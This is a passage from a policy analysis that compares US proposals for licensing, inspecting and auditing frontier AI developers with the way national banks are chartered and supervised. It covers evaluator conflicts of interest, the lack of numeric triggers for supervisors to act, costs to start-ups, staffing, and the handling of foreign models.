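Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

A separate bipartisan bill, the Frontier Act, would make the largest developers hire federally accredited evaluators for ongoing safety reviews. Hughes objects that developers would choose and pay their own evaluators, as companies did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Accreditation would keep out unqualified evaluators, but a qualified one could still lose a client by being strict. The government could largely remove this conflict of interest by assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund.

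The White House has asked for less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before there are agreed standards to apply. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that received a bad audit would keep its legal right to operate.

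### The proposals side by side

The table sets the proposals beside the national bank system.

| | Entry | Inspection | Financial security | Measured triggers | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National banks | Charter | Government examiners | Capital and deposit insurance | Capital ratios force supervisors to act | Yes |
| National AI Charter Act | Charter, renewed every ten years | Federal inspectors and testing | AI bonds, but no stated capital minimum | $1 billion value decides who approves | Yes, by shutdown |
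| Wills | Licence tied to supervision | Government supervisors | None | Compute decides who is covered | In extreme cases |
| Hughes | None | Resident government examiners | None | None, but a pass-or-fail shutdown drill | None |
| Thomas | Compulsory membership and tests for each model | Industry body's staff | None | Compute decides who joins | Suspension of a model |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | None | Private verifiers | None | $500 million revenue decides who is covered | No licence to revoke |
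| White House accord | None | Auditors hired by the companies | None | None | No licence to revoke |

The AI proposals use numbers mostly to define which companies the rules cover. No proposal in the table includes a number that would require a supervisor to act against a developer, the way a falling capital ratio requires one to act against a bank. Mehta's scores attempt to provide such a number, but they are not ready for that use.

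The lack of financial security is easier to fix, because Congress could add a bond to compensate victims or a shared insurance pool to any of these plans without changing who inspects the developers.

### Objections to bank-style licensing

Critics fear that licensing would protect the largest developers from competition. Smith, who favours licensing, accepts that sprawling rules could entrench a handful of powerful companies. Thomas replies that the cost of taking part is tiny compared with the cost of frontier computing. That is true if only frontier developers need a licence. For a developer that spends $5 billion a year on computing, paying for 20 examiners at $1 million each would add 0.4% to that bill. But Jayapal's charter would cover every AI company, and a start-up with $50 million in annual sales would spend 4% of its revenue on two examiners. The objection is much stronger against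 Jayapal's plan than against Wills's.

Governments may also lack the people to do the work. Wills suggests that talented staff might accept lower pay to serve the public and make important decisions. Some would, but probably not enough. The draft Great American AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, pay technical experts more than the normal civil-service scale. This suggests that Thomas is too pessimistic about Congress, although the higher pay could still be far below $1 million.

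Speed is a harder problem, and both sides cite it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports an industry body because frontier AI moves much faster than federal rulemaking. Wills answers that supervisors can change what they ask for without writing a new rule. This solves the problem for inspection, but not for approval before release, where a developer has to wait for a decision. Examiners who had followed a model since its early design, as Hughes proposes, could reach that decision sooner than officials who first saw the model in a government laboratory.

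If every American developer had to wait, foreign companies would gain. Thomas would forbid cloud companies and other suppliers from offering a foreign model in the United States until it had met the same standards. For models that anyone can download, the supervisor would keep a list of tested versions, and a business that used one would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas admits that a determined individual could evade these rules, but expects them to cover most business use. The rules would reduce the commercial disadvantage to American companies, but they would not stop a foreign developer from building a dangerous model and using it at home. To address that risk, Thomas looks to eventual agreements in which countries test their own companies' models and accept each other's results.

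Finally, a licence might persuade people that a developer was safe even if nobody could tell whether it was. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized one proposed framework for relying on measurements and definitions that do not exist. The framework left the missing tests for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop later, with the companies it would test. Even a simpler definition can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies had to report.

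Harding (2026) reports in *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* that Andrew Bailey, who heads the Bank of England, which supervises British banks, thinks understanding and controlling powerful AI systems should come before regulating them. Wills would reply that supervision is a way to gain that understanding, because developers hold most of the evidence and outsiders need a legal right to see it. A government could act on both views by starting with compulsory access and testing, and giving its examiners power to stop an obvious danger, without certifying that any model was safe. If it did issue licences, each should list the dangers that examiners had tested for and those they could not yet test for.
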